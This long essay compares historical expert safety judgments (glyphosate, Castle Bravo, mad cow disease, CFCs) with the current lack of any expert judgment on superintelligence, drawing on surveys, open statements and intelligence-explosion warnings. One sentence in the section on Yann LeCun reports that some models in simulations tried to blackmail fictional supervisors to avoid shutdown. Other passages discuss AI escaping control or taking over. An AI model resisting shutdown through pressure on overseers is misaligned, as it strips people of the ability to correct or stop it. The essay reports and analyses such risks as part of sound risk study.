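In 2022, a federal appeals court threw out the EPA's human-health finding on glyphosate and ordered a new review, which the agency has not yet finished. On 25 June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 7–2 for Monsanto, now owned by Bayer, against John Durnell, a Missouri man who blamed Roundup for his lymphoma. The ruling was about who decides what a label must say. National Law Review's *Roundup®, FIFRA, and Federal Uniformity* (2026) explains that federal law prevents states from requiring a cancer warning that the EPA does not require. The Court did not decide whether glyphosate causes cancer, and neither did the Missouri judge who approved a $7.25 billion settlement of other Roundup claims in November.

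That same month, the National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences, a US government research body, released three papers that had not yet been peer-reviewed and contained no new experiments. The researchers found a positive association between glyphosate herbicides and blood cancers in people, and signs of cancer in some animal studies. But they wrote that the effects were generally small and inconsistent, and that they could not reasonably rule out chance in the human data.

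Health Nerd (2026), in *Glyphosate Still Probably Doesn’t Cause Cancer*, notes that the two human studies the researchers rated highest showed no link with non-Hodgkin lymphoma. He adds that in the largest recent rat study, tumours appeared mostly at 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day. To match that dose, a 75-kilogram adult would have to swallow 3.75 grams a day, the amount in 125 kilograms of oats containing the most glyphosate that American law allows. This is reassuring about food but less so about people who spray the chemical for a living, because even a small increase in their risk could be worth preventing.

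President Trump and his health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., each have reasons to want a particular answer. Trump signed an order in February 2026 to increase domestic production of glyphosate. Kennedy, who requested the new research, was on a legal team that won a Roundup case in 2018. The EPA expected to publish its own assessment around the end of 2026.

### Which assurances held up?

| Claim | Result so far |
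|---|---|
| Bt pollen does little harm to monarch populations | Held up |
| Genes that spread to wild plants do no environmental harm | No harm found by 2016 |
| Refuges delay resistance in insects | Held up where refuges were adequate |
| Weeds are unlikely to evolve resistance to glyphosate | Failed |
| New forms of dicamba can be used without serious drift damage | Failed from 2017; stricter rules now on trial |
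| Glyphosate does not cause cancer in people | Disputed |

No single verdict on modified crops could be right about all their environmental effects. The National Academies received impassioned requests for a simple, authoritative answer and declined to give one. Even the two common traits, insect resistance and herbicide resistance, had quite different effects, which also depended on how the crops were used. Planting glyphosate-resistant soya across much of the American Midwest and spraying little besides glyphosate changed how weeds evolved, while planting it in one field and spraying occasionally would hardly have done so.

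## What separated these judgments from ones that failed?

The experts whose judgments held up mostly assumed the worst about things nobody had measured. In three comparable failures, experts made favourable guesses about such things instead. Other explanations, such as the experts' impartiality or a reassuring precedent in nature, fit the six cases much less well.

Each failure has something in common with one of the successes. The physicists behind the Castle Bravo test came from the same laboratory that produced the report on whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. The scientists who assessed mad cow disease in Britain, like the National Academies, had to decide whether a common food was safe. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), like recombinant DNA, were a new invention whose hazards experts looked for early.

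### Castle Bravo's yield

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded an experimental hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. Brookings' *Castle Bravo the largest U.S. nuclear explosion* puts the expected yield at 5 or 6 megatons, and Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* puts it at 6 or 7. The bomb released 15 megatons, about a thousand times the energy of the Hiroshima bomb.

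The designers' mistake was to treat the lithium-7 in the fuel as almost inert. The fuel was a solid compound of lithium and deuterium, and about 60% of the lithium was lithium-7. The other 40% was lithium-6. When a neutron hits lithium-6, the nucleus splits into helium and tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen that fuses very easily with deuterium.

But a fast enough neutron also splits lithium-7 into helium and tritium, leaving the neutron free to cause more reactions. The neutron needs about 3 MeV of energy, and the fusion of deuterium with tritium in the bomb produced plenty with 14 MeV. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal article about the Large Hadron Collider, instead describes lithium-7 turning into lithium-6, a reaction that also happens but contributed much less. It adds that the same mistake caused a later test in the series, Castle Romeo, to yield 11 megatons, three times its prediction.

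On 18 February 1954, eleven days before the Castle Bravo test, its designers sent a message that gave an upper limit of about 15 megatons, the yield the test went on to produce. *Castle Bravo Fifty Years of Legend and Lore* (Kunkle and Ristvet, 2013) quotes the message as saying that this yield "is not expected but should be allowed for in safety considerations". The usual story is that 15 megatons came as a complete surprise, and Alex Wellerstein's blog, Restricted Data (2013), gives 6 megatons as the maximum anyone predicted. William Ogle, who led the scientific group at the test, had been even more cautious than the designers. In December 1953 he told planners to keep aircraft far enough away for a yield above 15 megatons, which may have saved the crews' lives.

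The laboratory therefore produced both a best estimate, which was far too low, and a worst-case limit, which just about held. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller needed only a limit, so they could assume that nitrogen nuclei fused whenever they touched. If the Bravo designers had similarly counted all the lithium-7 as fuel, they would have had 2.5 times as much usable lithium. Multiplying their predicted yield of 6 megatons by 2.5 gives 15, the actual yield. The match is partly a coincidence, since much of the bomb's energy came from uranium split by fusion neutrons, but the assumption would have shown them that the yield could be well above their prediction.

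### Castle Bravo's fallout

The planners also judged that the nearby inhabited islands would be safe from fallout. Kunkle and Ristvet argue that this judgment failed for reasons that had little to do with the yield.

The planners expected most of the radioactive debris to rise into the stratosphere and stay there until it was too weak and scattered to hurt anyone. They expected this because fine dust from the Krakatoa eruption of 1883 had stayed up for a long time, and because searchers could account for only about 5% of the debris from the 10.4-megaton Mike test of 1952. So they modelled the source of dangerous fallout as a column 15 miles wide that stopped at the base of the stratosphere.

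They then added safety margins:

- They allowed for 12 hours of significant fallout, although experience suggested 6.
- They counted particles as small as 70 micrometres across instead of stopping at 100, which doubled the danger area.
- They widened the area by 15 degrees on each side instead of 10.

The explosion pulverised about ten million tons of coral and carried it into a cloud that spread to about 100 miles across. Coral grains up to half a millimetre wide, much too heavy to stay in the stratosphere, reached Rongelap Atoll. Potentially lethal fallout began landing on the atoll's uninhabited northern islands, 110 miles from the explosion, within five hours. To fall 60,000 feet in that time, the grains must have dropped at about 12,000 feet an hour, more than twice the rate the planners had assumed.

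The fallout exposed about 665 islanders to too much radiation. It also landed on a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died. Los Alamos National Laboratory puts the affected area at 7,000 square miles.

Kunkle and Ristvet think the islands would have been contaminated even if the bomb had worked as designed. A 7-megaton test later that spring produced a cloud 45 miles wide within ten minutes, compared with 75 miles for Bravo, and every test at Bikini in the series left measurable radioactivity on Rongelap. Bravo would presumably have delivered a lower dose if it had worked as designed. Both men worked for institutions that take part in the American nuclear programme, but they don't excuse the planners, because they attribute the contamination to a mistake in the safety analysis rather than a mistake about the bomb.

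The margins failed because they were added to predictions from a wrong model. Adding five degrees to the edge of a plume doesn't help much if the cloud it comes from is six or seven times as wide as expected. Navy scientists had also scaled up the fallout pattern from a small surface explosion in Nevada, and they too predicted that the inhabited atolls would be well clear of danger. But Bravo was nearly 14,000 times as powerful as the Nevada test, and it blew up wet coral instead of dry desert soil.

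In July 1953 Harold Plank, who had directed the aircraft that sampled the Mike cloud, warned that some fallout might have come from the part of the cloud in the stratosphere. The planners gave this some weight, but they calculated that such particles would take more than 12 hours to land and would be fairly harmless by then. Nobody had measured fallout over large areas of open sea, so much of Mike's missing 95% may have fallen into the Pacific.

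### Mad cow disease

Bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, destroys the brains of cattle. British vets identified it in 1986 and soon suspected the animals' feed, which contained protein from the remains of other cattle and sheep. Farmers had used such feed for decades, so the judgment that followed was about a food practice and a new disease rather than a new technology. It is only loosely comparable to the judgment about modified crops.

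In April 1988 the government asked four scientists, led by the Oxford zoologist Richard Southwood, to assess the danger. That July, while they were still working, the government banned cattle and sheep feed containing ruminant protein. Southwood's group reported in February 1989. Hansard (1989), the official record of Parliament, gives the group's conclusion that the risk to people "appears remote" and that BSE was "most unlikely" to have any implications for human health.

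The group relied heavily on evidence from scrapie, a similar disease of sheep. British people had been eating sheep with scrapie for at least two centuries, apparently without harm. If BSE was scrapie that had reached cattle through their feed, it would probably not infect people either. This was a large and very long natural experiment, but it was relevant to BSE only if the two diseases behaved alike. The group warned in its report that if its assessment was wrong, "the implications would be extremely serious".

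Ministers repeated the reassurance much more often than the warning. In April 1989, according to Hansard, the opposition MP Ron Davies asked whether the ministry had assessed the danger of eating cattle that were infected but did not yet look ill. The junior agriculture minister stretched Southwood's general conclusion by quoting it as the answer. The question mattered because BSE takes about five years to develop and farmers send most cattle to slaughter before that age. Roy Anderson and colleagues later estimated that people had eaten roughly 700,000 infected animals.

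In November 1989 the government banned cattle brains, spinal cords and some other organs from human food, although Southwood's group had recommended this only for baby food. In May 1990 vets found a similar disease in a pet cat. Cats were not known to catch scrapie, so the case was evidence that BSE could infect animals that scrapie could not. Officials still said beef was safe.

On 20 March 1996 the health secretary, Stephen Dorrell, told Parliament that ten people had a new form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disease, and that the most likely cause was exposure to BSE. The National CJD Research & Surveillance Unit (2025) counted 178 British deaths from this variant by 10 February 2025, of which pathologists had confirmed 123. It recorded none from 2018 onwards.

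That is about three deaths per million people, so the risk to any one person did turn out to be remote. But Southwood's group had said there would probably be no effect on human health, and that was wrong. The death toll could also have been much higher. Some early projections exceeded 100,000 deaths, and a later survey of stored appendixes suggested that about 1 in 2,000 Britons carry the abnormal protein linked to the disease. Nobody knows whether any of them will become ill.

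A government inquiry led by the judge Nicholas Phillips reported in October 2000. It found that the government had not lied, because ministers and officials had believed the risk was remote. But they had been so worried about causing a panic that they reassured people too much, and the public felt betrayed in 1996. The inquiry also rejected the theory that BSE was ordinary scrapie, and judged that the disease had probably started in the 1970s, perhaps with a mutation in a single animal.

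The Scientist's *BSE inquiry out in the open* reports that neither Southwood nor his three colleagues had done active research on spongiform diseases. They also had more doubts than the public heard. Drug companies used serum from British cattle to make vaccines and other medicines until 1991. According to Farmers Weekly's *Government adviser saw BSE risk to humans in 1989* (1998), the inquiry heard that Southwood had thought there was a "moderately high" risk of passing on BSE by injection, and had written privately about his anxiety in July 1989. Injecting an infectious agent is usually more dangerous than eating it, so he could consistently believe that beef was safe and serum wasn't. But anyone who read only the published conclusion would have thought both risks were "remote".

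Modified food was much easier to test than beef, because a developer could feed mice a huge dose of the new protein. In 1989 nobody could test a piece of beef for BSE, and the main way to detect the infectious agent was to inject brain tissue into an animal and wait months or years. Nobody knew how much it took to infect a cow, either. Researchers later found that a gram of infected brain could be enough, which helps explain why more than 40,000 cattle born after the 1988 feed ban still caught the disease, mostly from traces of infected material in their feed.

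The two judgments are most alike on slow effects, since neither group of experts could wait decades for an answer. The National Academies had better grounds for doubting such effects, because the new proteins in modified food mostly break down in the gut and can't multiply, whereas the agent that causes BSE multiplies and survives cooking and digestion.

### CFCs and the ozone layer

Refrigerators in the 1920s used gases that could poison people or catch fire. CFCs did neither, as their inventor, the chemist Thomas Midgley, demonstrated in 1930 by breathing in a lungful and blowing out a candle. According to Visionlearning's *Scientific Research*, Freon, the best-known brand, had 15% of the refrigerant market by 1938, and sales of aerosol cans that used CFCs reached 2.3 billion in 1968.

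Experts originally judged that CFCs would not burn or poison people in ordinary use, and that judgment held up. Damage to the ozone layer does not refute it, because it did not cover that harm. The experts on CFCs mostly left out the important danger, whereas those at Bikini considered the right danger but misjudged it.

But at least one expert did make the broader claim. In 1973 James Lovelock and two colleagues reported finding CFCs in the air all the way down the Atlantic. The amounts suggested that nearly all the CFC-11 ever made was still in the atmosphere. They wrote that its presence was "no conceivable hazard".

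The following year Molina and Rowland, in *Stratospheric sink for chlorofluoromethanes*, worked out what would happen to the gas:

1. CFCs do not dissolve in rain or react with anything in the lower air, so they last for decades and slowly drift up to the stratosphere.
2. Strong ultraviolet light there breaks off a chlorine atom.
3. The chlorine takes an oxygen atom from a molecule of ozone: Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂.
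4. The product meets a loose oxygen atom and releases the chlorine: ClO + O → Cl + O₂.

The chlorine atom can then repeat the reaction, destroying tens of thousands of ozone molecules before something else removes it. Ozone absorbs ultraviolet light that would otherwise cause skin cancer and damage crops.

CFCs were safe in a kitchen because they hardly reacted with anything, and for the same reason they survived long enough to reach the ozone layer. More thorough toxicity tests would not have revealed the problem. A small trial would not have revealed it either, because the harm depended on the total amount released worldwide. Manufacturers were making about 800,000 tonnes a year by 1974.

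Rowland's commentary in *This Week's Citation Classic* (1987) follows the concern about CFCs through to an international convention in 1985 and an agreement to control them in September 1987. By then British scientists had found a huge seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. Molina and Rowland had expected a gradual thinning elsewhere, and nobody had predicted the reactions on icy clouds that caused the Antarctic hole. In 1975 another scientist pointed out that CFCs are also powerful greenhouse gases.

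In 1974, biologists asked how a gene might get from a laboratory into the public, and then tested several of the steps. For more than forty years, nobody traced what happened to CFCs in the same way. Doing so would have been very hard in 1930, when scientists were only starting to explain how the ozone layer forms. By 1973 the necessary chemistry was known, and Molina and Rowland worked out the problem within months of asking where the gas went.

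### Eight explanations and six cases

People suggest many features that explain why some safety judgments hold up. The table shows which of eight such features were present in four judgments, based on what the experts had at the time: the judgment about *E. coli* K-12 as it stood around 1980, the National Academies' 2016 judgment, the Bravo planners' judgment about fallout, and Lovelock's claim about CFCs in the air. A dagger marks a success that lacked the feature or a failure that had it.

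| Feature | Ignition | Recombinant DNA | Modified food | Bravo | BSE | CFCs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named mechanism for the harm | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes † | No | No |
| Large margin under pessimistic assumptions | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | No | No |
| Natural precedent | No † | Yes | Yes | Yes † | Yes † | No |
| Small, reversible trials | No † | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| Short latency | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes † | No | No |
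| Critics with access to the evidence | No † | Yes | Partly | No | No | Yes † |
| Experts without a stake | No † | No † | Partly | No | Yes † | Partly |
| Narrow claim | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes † | No | No |

Some of these entries are debatable. For example, the Bravo planners did have safety margins, and I count those margins as absent only because they were based on an optimistic model.

Impartiality is the worst explanation of why some judgments held up and others failed. The physicists wanted their bomb and the biologists wanted to get on with their research, yet both groups were right, while Southwood and his colleagues, academics with no interest in selling beef, were wrong. Knowing about spongiform diseases would probably have helped them more than their independence did. Having a stake in the outcome may matter more for how a judgment is used afterwards than for whether it is right.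 The ministry that passed on Southwood's reassurance, for example, was responsible for supporting farmers as well as for protecting people who ate beef.

A natural precedent is only as reliable as its similarity to the new case. Coarse coral did not stay in the stratosphere as fine volcanic dust had. Scrapie had not harmed people, but that did not show BSE was safe, because BSE was a different disease. The physicists who defended particle colliders also had to correct their argument from cosmic rays, because natural collisions differ from those in a collider.

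The ignition judgment was correct even though the work was secret and had no outside critics. Anyone could check Lovelock's claim about CFCs, and Molina and Rowland overturned it within about a year. A judgment can therefore be right without outside critics, but they expose wrong ones sooner. To catch errors earlier still, Ord and colleagues suggest splitting a risk assessment between two teams, one trying to estimate the danger objectively and the other trying to show that the danger exists. The teams would take turns criticising each other's work.

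Short latency and small trials also help mainly after a mistake. Bravo's fallout hurt people within hours, so the planners learned almost immediately that their model was wrong, but too late to protect those people. With BSE and CFCs, the delay let the damage build up for years. Latency and trial size help explain why some failures grew so large, but not why the experts were wrong.

Naming a mechanism and making a narrow claim look like better explanations, since all three successes did both at least in part. But the Bravo planners also had a detailed account of how fallout travels and made a claim about specific islands, and their judgment failed because the account left out the route that mattered. The ignition argument was less vulnerable to such an omission because so much of it concerned heat loss.

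### What the experts assumed about the gaps

A large margin under pessimistic assumptions is the only feature in the table without an exception. It seems to have worked because of how the experts treated what they didn't know.

| Case | What nobody had measured | What the experts assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Ignition | How readily nitrogen nuclei fuse | They fuse whenever they touch |
| Recombinant DNA | Whether a tumour virus's genes could escape from bacteria | They might, so the work needs strict containment until someone tests it |
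| StarLink maize | Whether its Bt protein causes allergies | It might, so people should not eat it |
| Bravo's yield | How much lithium-7 adds to the explosion | Almost nothing |
| Bravo's fallout | Where most of Mike's debris went | It stayed in the stratosphere |
| BSE | Whether it can infect people | It behaves like scrapie, which doesn't |
| CFCs | What happens to the gas in the air | Nothing harmful |

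Modified food fits this pattern less well than the other two successes. Regulators assumed the worst about StarLink's protein, but nobody makes that assumption about small effects that take decades to appear. If the judgment on modified food ever proves wrong, it will probably be because of such an effect.

Assuming the worst is also much easier in some fields than in others. Physics sets a rough upper limit on how often two nuclei can react, so the three physicists could assume the maximum rate and still get a reassuring answer. Southwood's group had no such limit. In the worst case, BSE could infect anyone who ate beef, and acting on that would have meant banning beef over a disease that might never harm anyone.

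The government also had a less drastic option: it could have banned cattle brain and spinal cord, which carry most of the infection, from all human food a year or more before it did. Few people would have missed them. Similarly, after Asilomar, biologists postponed the most worrying experiments and let the rest continue. Experts who cannot show that the worst case is harmless can still look for precautions that require little sacrifice.

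### Could chance explain the pattern?

With eight features and only six cases, some feature may fit well by chance. If a coin toss decided whether each feature was present in each case, a particular feature would have a 1 in 64 chance of appearing in every success and no failure. The chance that at least one of the eight would do so is about 12%, or about 60% if we allow each feature one exception.

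The real situation is worse than this, because the cases were not a random sample and it is easy to find features that fit once we know how the cases ended. A fair test would apply the explanation to judgments that did not help suggest it, such as those on asbestos, radiation limits and the other alarms that researchers have studied. The failed assurance about glyphosate fits the explanation, because Monsanto's scientists assumed that weeds had no easier way to survive than altering one enzyme. The regulators' choice of small refuges for rootworm also fits, although most of their advisers wanted larger ones.

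Even so, experts make favourable assumptions all the time, and most of them do no harm. Such an assumption means only that the judgment could fail even if nobody made a mistake in the parts they checked.

### Do the mechanisms only look clear in hindsight?

Nitrogen fusion seems well understood now, partly because scientists measured it after the war. So a sceptic could say that the physicists of 1945 were as ignorant as Southwood's group and were right by luck.

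The best reply is to look at what people wrote before they knew the answer. The government's internal history of the bomb project described the electrical forces between nuclei as "among the best understood phenomena of modern physics", in a passage that Restricted Data reproduces. This description was correct, and it was written several years before anyone measured how readily nitrogen fuses. Southwood's report, by contrast, warned about the consequences of being wrong. The Bravo planners knew they could not find most of Mike's debris, and Lovelock's own measurements implied that nothing in the lower air was removing CFCs.

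So the important gaps in the evidence were visible in advance. But such gaps are common, and people mostly remember the ones that led to disaster. In 1975 an observer could have listed a dozen unanswered questions about recombinant DNA, nearly all of which turned out not to matter. Experts can compare the judgments that held up with the ones that failed to learn where to look for trouble, but they can't use the comparison to predict which gap will cause it.

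### Luck on both sides

A judgment can be reasonable and still turn out wrong. If Southwood's group thought there was a 5% chance that BSE would infect people, "most unlikely" was a fair description, and we should expect one in twenty such judgments to fail. The group's estimate may have been reasonable on the evidence of 1989. Repeating it after a cat fell ill is harder to defend.

Luck also affected how Castle Bravo ended. Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, told the press that the wind had shifted and blown the fallout over the islands, but the task force's own records contradict him. According to Kunkle and Ristvet, the forecast for the important upper winds was off by only about 10 degrees, which is within the normal error. At a distance of 110 miles, that moves the fallout's path by about 19 miles. The inhabited islands were near the edge of the fallout, so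 an equal error in the other direction might have spared them most of it.

The planners' theory would then have seemed to pass another test. It had seemed to pass one in 1952, when Mike's debris vanished and nobody on the islands fell ill, so a list of successful safety judgments compiled in 1953 could have included it.

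## Is there an expert safety judgment on superintelligence?

As of November 2026, no group of experts had concluded that superintelligence, built in a specified way, would not cause a specified harm. Researchers have published surveys, warnings and open letters, and their estimates of the chance of catastrophe range from 0% to 80%. AI companies make safety judgments about models they have already built, but those judgments don't cover superintelligence.

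### What the Statement on Superintelligence asks for

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is both "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably". The institute, an American nonprofit, launched the Statement on 22 October 2025, and by July 2026 it had 71,390 signatures.

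The signatories named in Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) include the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, the political strategist Steve Bannon and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI. The Center for AI Safety counts five Nobel laureates and the two most cited scientists of all time among the signatories. But anyone could sign, so the number of signatures doesn't measure scientific opinion.

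Nobody has defined how much agreement would count as a broad consensus, or who would certify it. The dispute over genetically modified food shows why this could matter. Most members of a large American scientific society thought such food was safe, yet hundreds of researchers denied that there was a consensus. The National Academies could then review the evidence on crops people were already eating, but no institution has a similar job for superintelligence.

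Another objection is that scientists can't test a system that nobody is allowed to build, so the ban might never end. Supporters can answer that researchers could still develop safety methods on weaker systems, and that physicists ruled out atmospheric ignition mostly by calculation. They could add that if scientists would have to build superintelligence to be convinced it was safe, that would be a good reason not to build it.

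The Statement also requires a consensus that development "will be" safe, not only that it can be, so scientists would have to judge the developers as well as the technology. A method that works when used carefully wouldn't be enough if a company in a hurry might skip it, much as the safety of dicamba depends on whether farmers follow the label.

Finally, a ban might fail because a country that ignored it could gain an advantage over those that complied. President Trump has stressed the importance of beating China. The risk of noncompliance is a serious objection to the ban, but it isn't evidence that superintelligence would be safe.

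Public support is easier to measure than scientific consensus, though the results depend on the question asked. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that the organisers' own polling found 64% of people agreed with the Statement and 5% preferred the status quo. A year later, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported that 64% of Americans held that view, while 27% thought the speed was about right. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. None of these results amounts to strong public support for building superintelligence.

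### What surveys of researchers found

The research group AI Impacts runs the largest surveys of AI researchers. It asks them how likely future advances in AI are to wipe out humanity or cause a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". AI Impacts published its newest results, from December 2024, in September 2026.

Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, reports that AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals in 2023. About one in ten replied, and the analysis included 1,580 people. Their median answer to the extinction question was 10% and their mean was 18.3%. In the 2023 survey, the median was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

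Individual answers varied widely around these averages. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that the middle 90% of answers in 2023 ranged from 0% to 70%. In the newer survey, which asked the question in three versions, 51% of respondents gave at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%.

People who worry about AI may have been more willing to answer. Self-selection can make a large difference. Before a public event on the subject at Harvard, the audience gave a median of about 50% to nearly the same question. But the low response rate isn't a reason to dismiss the worry, because about 760 published researchers, 51% of the 1,489 people who answered, shared it. The sample probably also includes too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less in the places AI Impacts looked.

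Different framings of a question can also produce substantially different results, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns. In the newest AI Impacts survey, the researchers' median forecast gave an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When AI Impacts asked when machines could take over every occupation, the date was 2098. The two questions are not identical, but the 56-year gap suggests that many respondents don't have a settled view.

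The extinction question also isn't about superintelligence specifically. Suppose one researcher is certain superintelligence will arrive and gives it a 10% chance of causing extinction. Another gives it only a 20% chance of arriving, but a 50% chance of causing extinction if it does. If neither sees any other route to extinction, both will answer 10%, even though the second thinks superintelligence is five times as dangerous.

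The respondents' answers are also easy to overstate. Aaron Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which thinks that building superintelligence with current methods would go catastrophically wrong. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), he described the median view as about a 10% chance that "this technology kills us all". But the question respondents answered also counted permanent disempowerment, which people could survive.

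The Forecasting Research Institute separated the pace of progress from the risk more clearly. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026 it asked its panel of AI experts about a catastrophe, caused by AI, in which more than 10% of the world's people die within five years. The experts answered for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, by 2030 AI can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks, which is close to superintelligence. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives these medians:

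| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Much of the disagreement about AI risk is therefore probably about how capable AI will become and how soon. But the forecasters also disagreed about what would happen once AI became that capable. Some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before a larger one could kill a tenth of humanity.

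The 10% in this table means something different from AI Impacts' 10%. An AI-designed plague that killed 15% of people would count in the table but might not count as extinction or permanent disempowerment. If machines permanently took control without killing anyone, only AI Impacts would count it.

In a smaller, more recent poll, the technology publication Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers from 1 to 9 October 2026, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. About 30% found it very plausible that an AI able to improve itself would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, another 33% found it somewhat plausible, and 8% not plausible at all. Nearly half expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be good.

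The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of AI causing extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of control, before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors at one university put the risk at 60–80%. Others called the risk low and the evidence very weak. Some refused to give a number because they thought too little was known, and surveys that ask for probabilities tend to miss that answer.

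### What experts have agreed on in writing

The closest thing to the National Academies' review of genetically modified food is the International AI Safety Report. More than 100 experts, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, published its second edition in February 2026. They judged that AI systems at the time lacked the abilities needed to escape human control permanently, but were improving at some of them. They didn't settle how likely such an escape is, because experts disagree widely.

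Researchers find it easier to agree on what still needs doing. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that its contributors agree that critical research on managing AI's risks is unfinished. That is hard to reconcile with a consensus that superintelligence would be safe.

The most prominent recent warning is about how fast AI could improve. In September 2026, Chan, Winter, Barto and colleagues argued in *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* that AI systems could soon do most of the work of building better AI systems. A few thousand people now do research on the most advanced models. Because software can be copied, full automation could add the equivalent of millions more researchers, and each generation of AI systems could help build a better one. Years of progress might then take months or less.

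The signatories cite Anthropic's report that its AI systems completed 26% of its internal research and development in August with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. They include Hinton, Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. The company scientists signed in a personal capacity, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026).

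Olson (2026), in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, notes that Chan and colleagues call such an explosion far from certain. A shortage of computing power, tasks that resist automation, diminishing returns or slow training runs could prevent it. They want outside auditors inside AI companies and the option to shut down dangerous experiments, because governments might have little time to act once an explosion began.

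In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic because he thought the industry was acting irresponsibly. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) collects several estimates of the chance of extinction that followed. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, put it at more than 10% within a decade. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50% without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Averaging these estimates would be a mistake because they cover different periods and rest on different assumptions.

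In July 2026 the open letter "Pacing the Frontier" brought up the atmospheric ignition case. Alex Zhao, a researcher at OpenAI, commented that the Manhattan Project had thought it might ignite the atmosphere and ran the test anyway. He feared that competition with China would lead people to take similar risks with AI. The comparison is unfair to the physicists, whose calculations had given them strong reasons by July 1945 to think ignition wouldn't happen. But his worry about a race doesn't depend on the comparison, and AI developers have no similar calculation to rely on.

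### Why some experts think the alarm is misplaced

Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, told CityNews that the doomsday arguments "don't really hold water" (*A look at AI doomsday scenarios*, 2026). He called them science fiction that helps AI companies recruit. Recruitment may be why some companies repeat the arguments, but it doesn't explain Coxon's resignation, and an argument can be right even if it helps a company.

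A better criticism is that the warnings are vague. Coxon himself admitted that it is "very difficult to convey specific scenarios". Some of the scenarios people do describe still need human help. In 2025, researchers at RAND, an American think tank, concluded that the safeguards around nuclear weapons prevented AI from causing a nuclear war at the time, though that could change if militaries let AI into the chain of decisions. In the researchers' bioweapon scenario, people planned and carried out the attack.

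Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks the risk of an unstoppable AI takeover is overblown. He told TVW that the biggest danger is that a few organisations will control AI, and through it the information people see. In 2019 he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that people seek power because evolution favoured those who did, and that machines have no such history. Critics usually reply that a system doesn't need a survival instinct to resist being switched off, because it can't achieve most goals once it is off. In simulations, some models have tried to blackmail fictional supervisors to avoid a shutdown. LeCun may still be right about systems designed differently, but people would have to build and test them to find out.

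Other academics are cautious for historical reasons. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), by a university researcher, says that AI researchers lost credibility after earlier generations promised too much, and became wary of speculation. It also notes that researchers now struggle to name a task that AI surely won't manage soon.

These are reasons to doubt that a takeover is likely, or that it deserves the most attention. None of them shows that a superintelligence built in a specified way would remain under control.

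### A "low" risk rating covers one model

Anthropic released the model Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. Its system card, the document describing Anthropic's tests of the model, rates the risk from misalignment as low. A misaligned model pursues aims its developers did not intend.

This is a safety judgment in the ordinary sense, because the company's staff used evidence about one model to assess one kind of harm from it. Their judgment may hold up if Opus 5.5 causes no such harm. But it would not automatically apply to a more capable successor, just as the National Academies' finding about the maize and soya on sale in 2016 did not cover every future crop.

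Hubinger leads alignment research at the company that built Opus 5.5 and rated its risk as low, and he thinks there is a greater than 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction within ten years. He can consistently accept both judgments because the low rating applies to a model its developers can test, while his estimate also covers systems that nobody has built yet.

A company could correctly rate ten models in a row as low risk and still be wrong to expect the eleventh to be low risk too. How strongly the ten ratings support that expectation depends on whether the eleventh model differs from the earlier ones in a way that affects risk.

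### How the disagreement compares with 1945 and 1975

In all three cases, people close to the work raised the alarm. Like Teller and Berg, many of those now warning about superintelligence are insiders who helped build modern AI or work for the companies developing it.

Expert opinion varies much more on superintelligence than it did in the earlier cases. Teller was less certain than Bethe in 1945, but no physicist who did the calculation is known to have thought ignition likely. The biologists at Asilomar argued bitterly over how strict the rules should be, yet nearly all of them voted for the same plan. AI researchers' estimates of the danger range from negligible to more likely than not, and they also disagree about whether to slow down. In the Cybernews poll, nearly 40% wanted to slow development of the most advanced systems.

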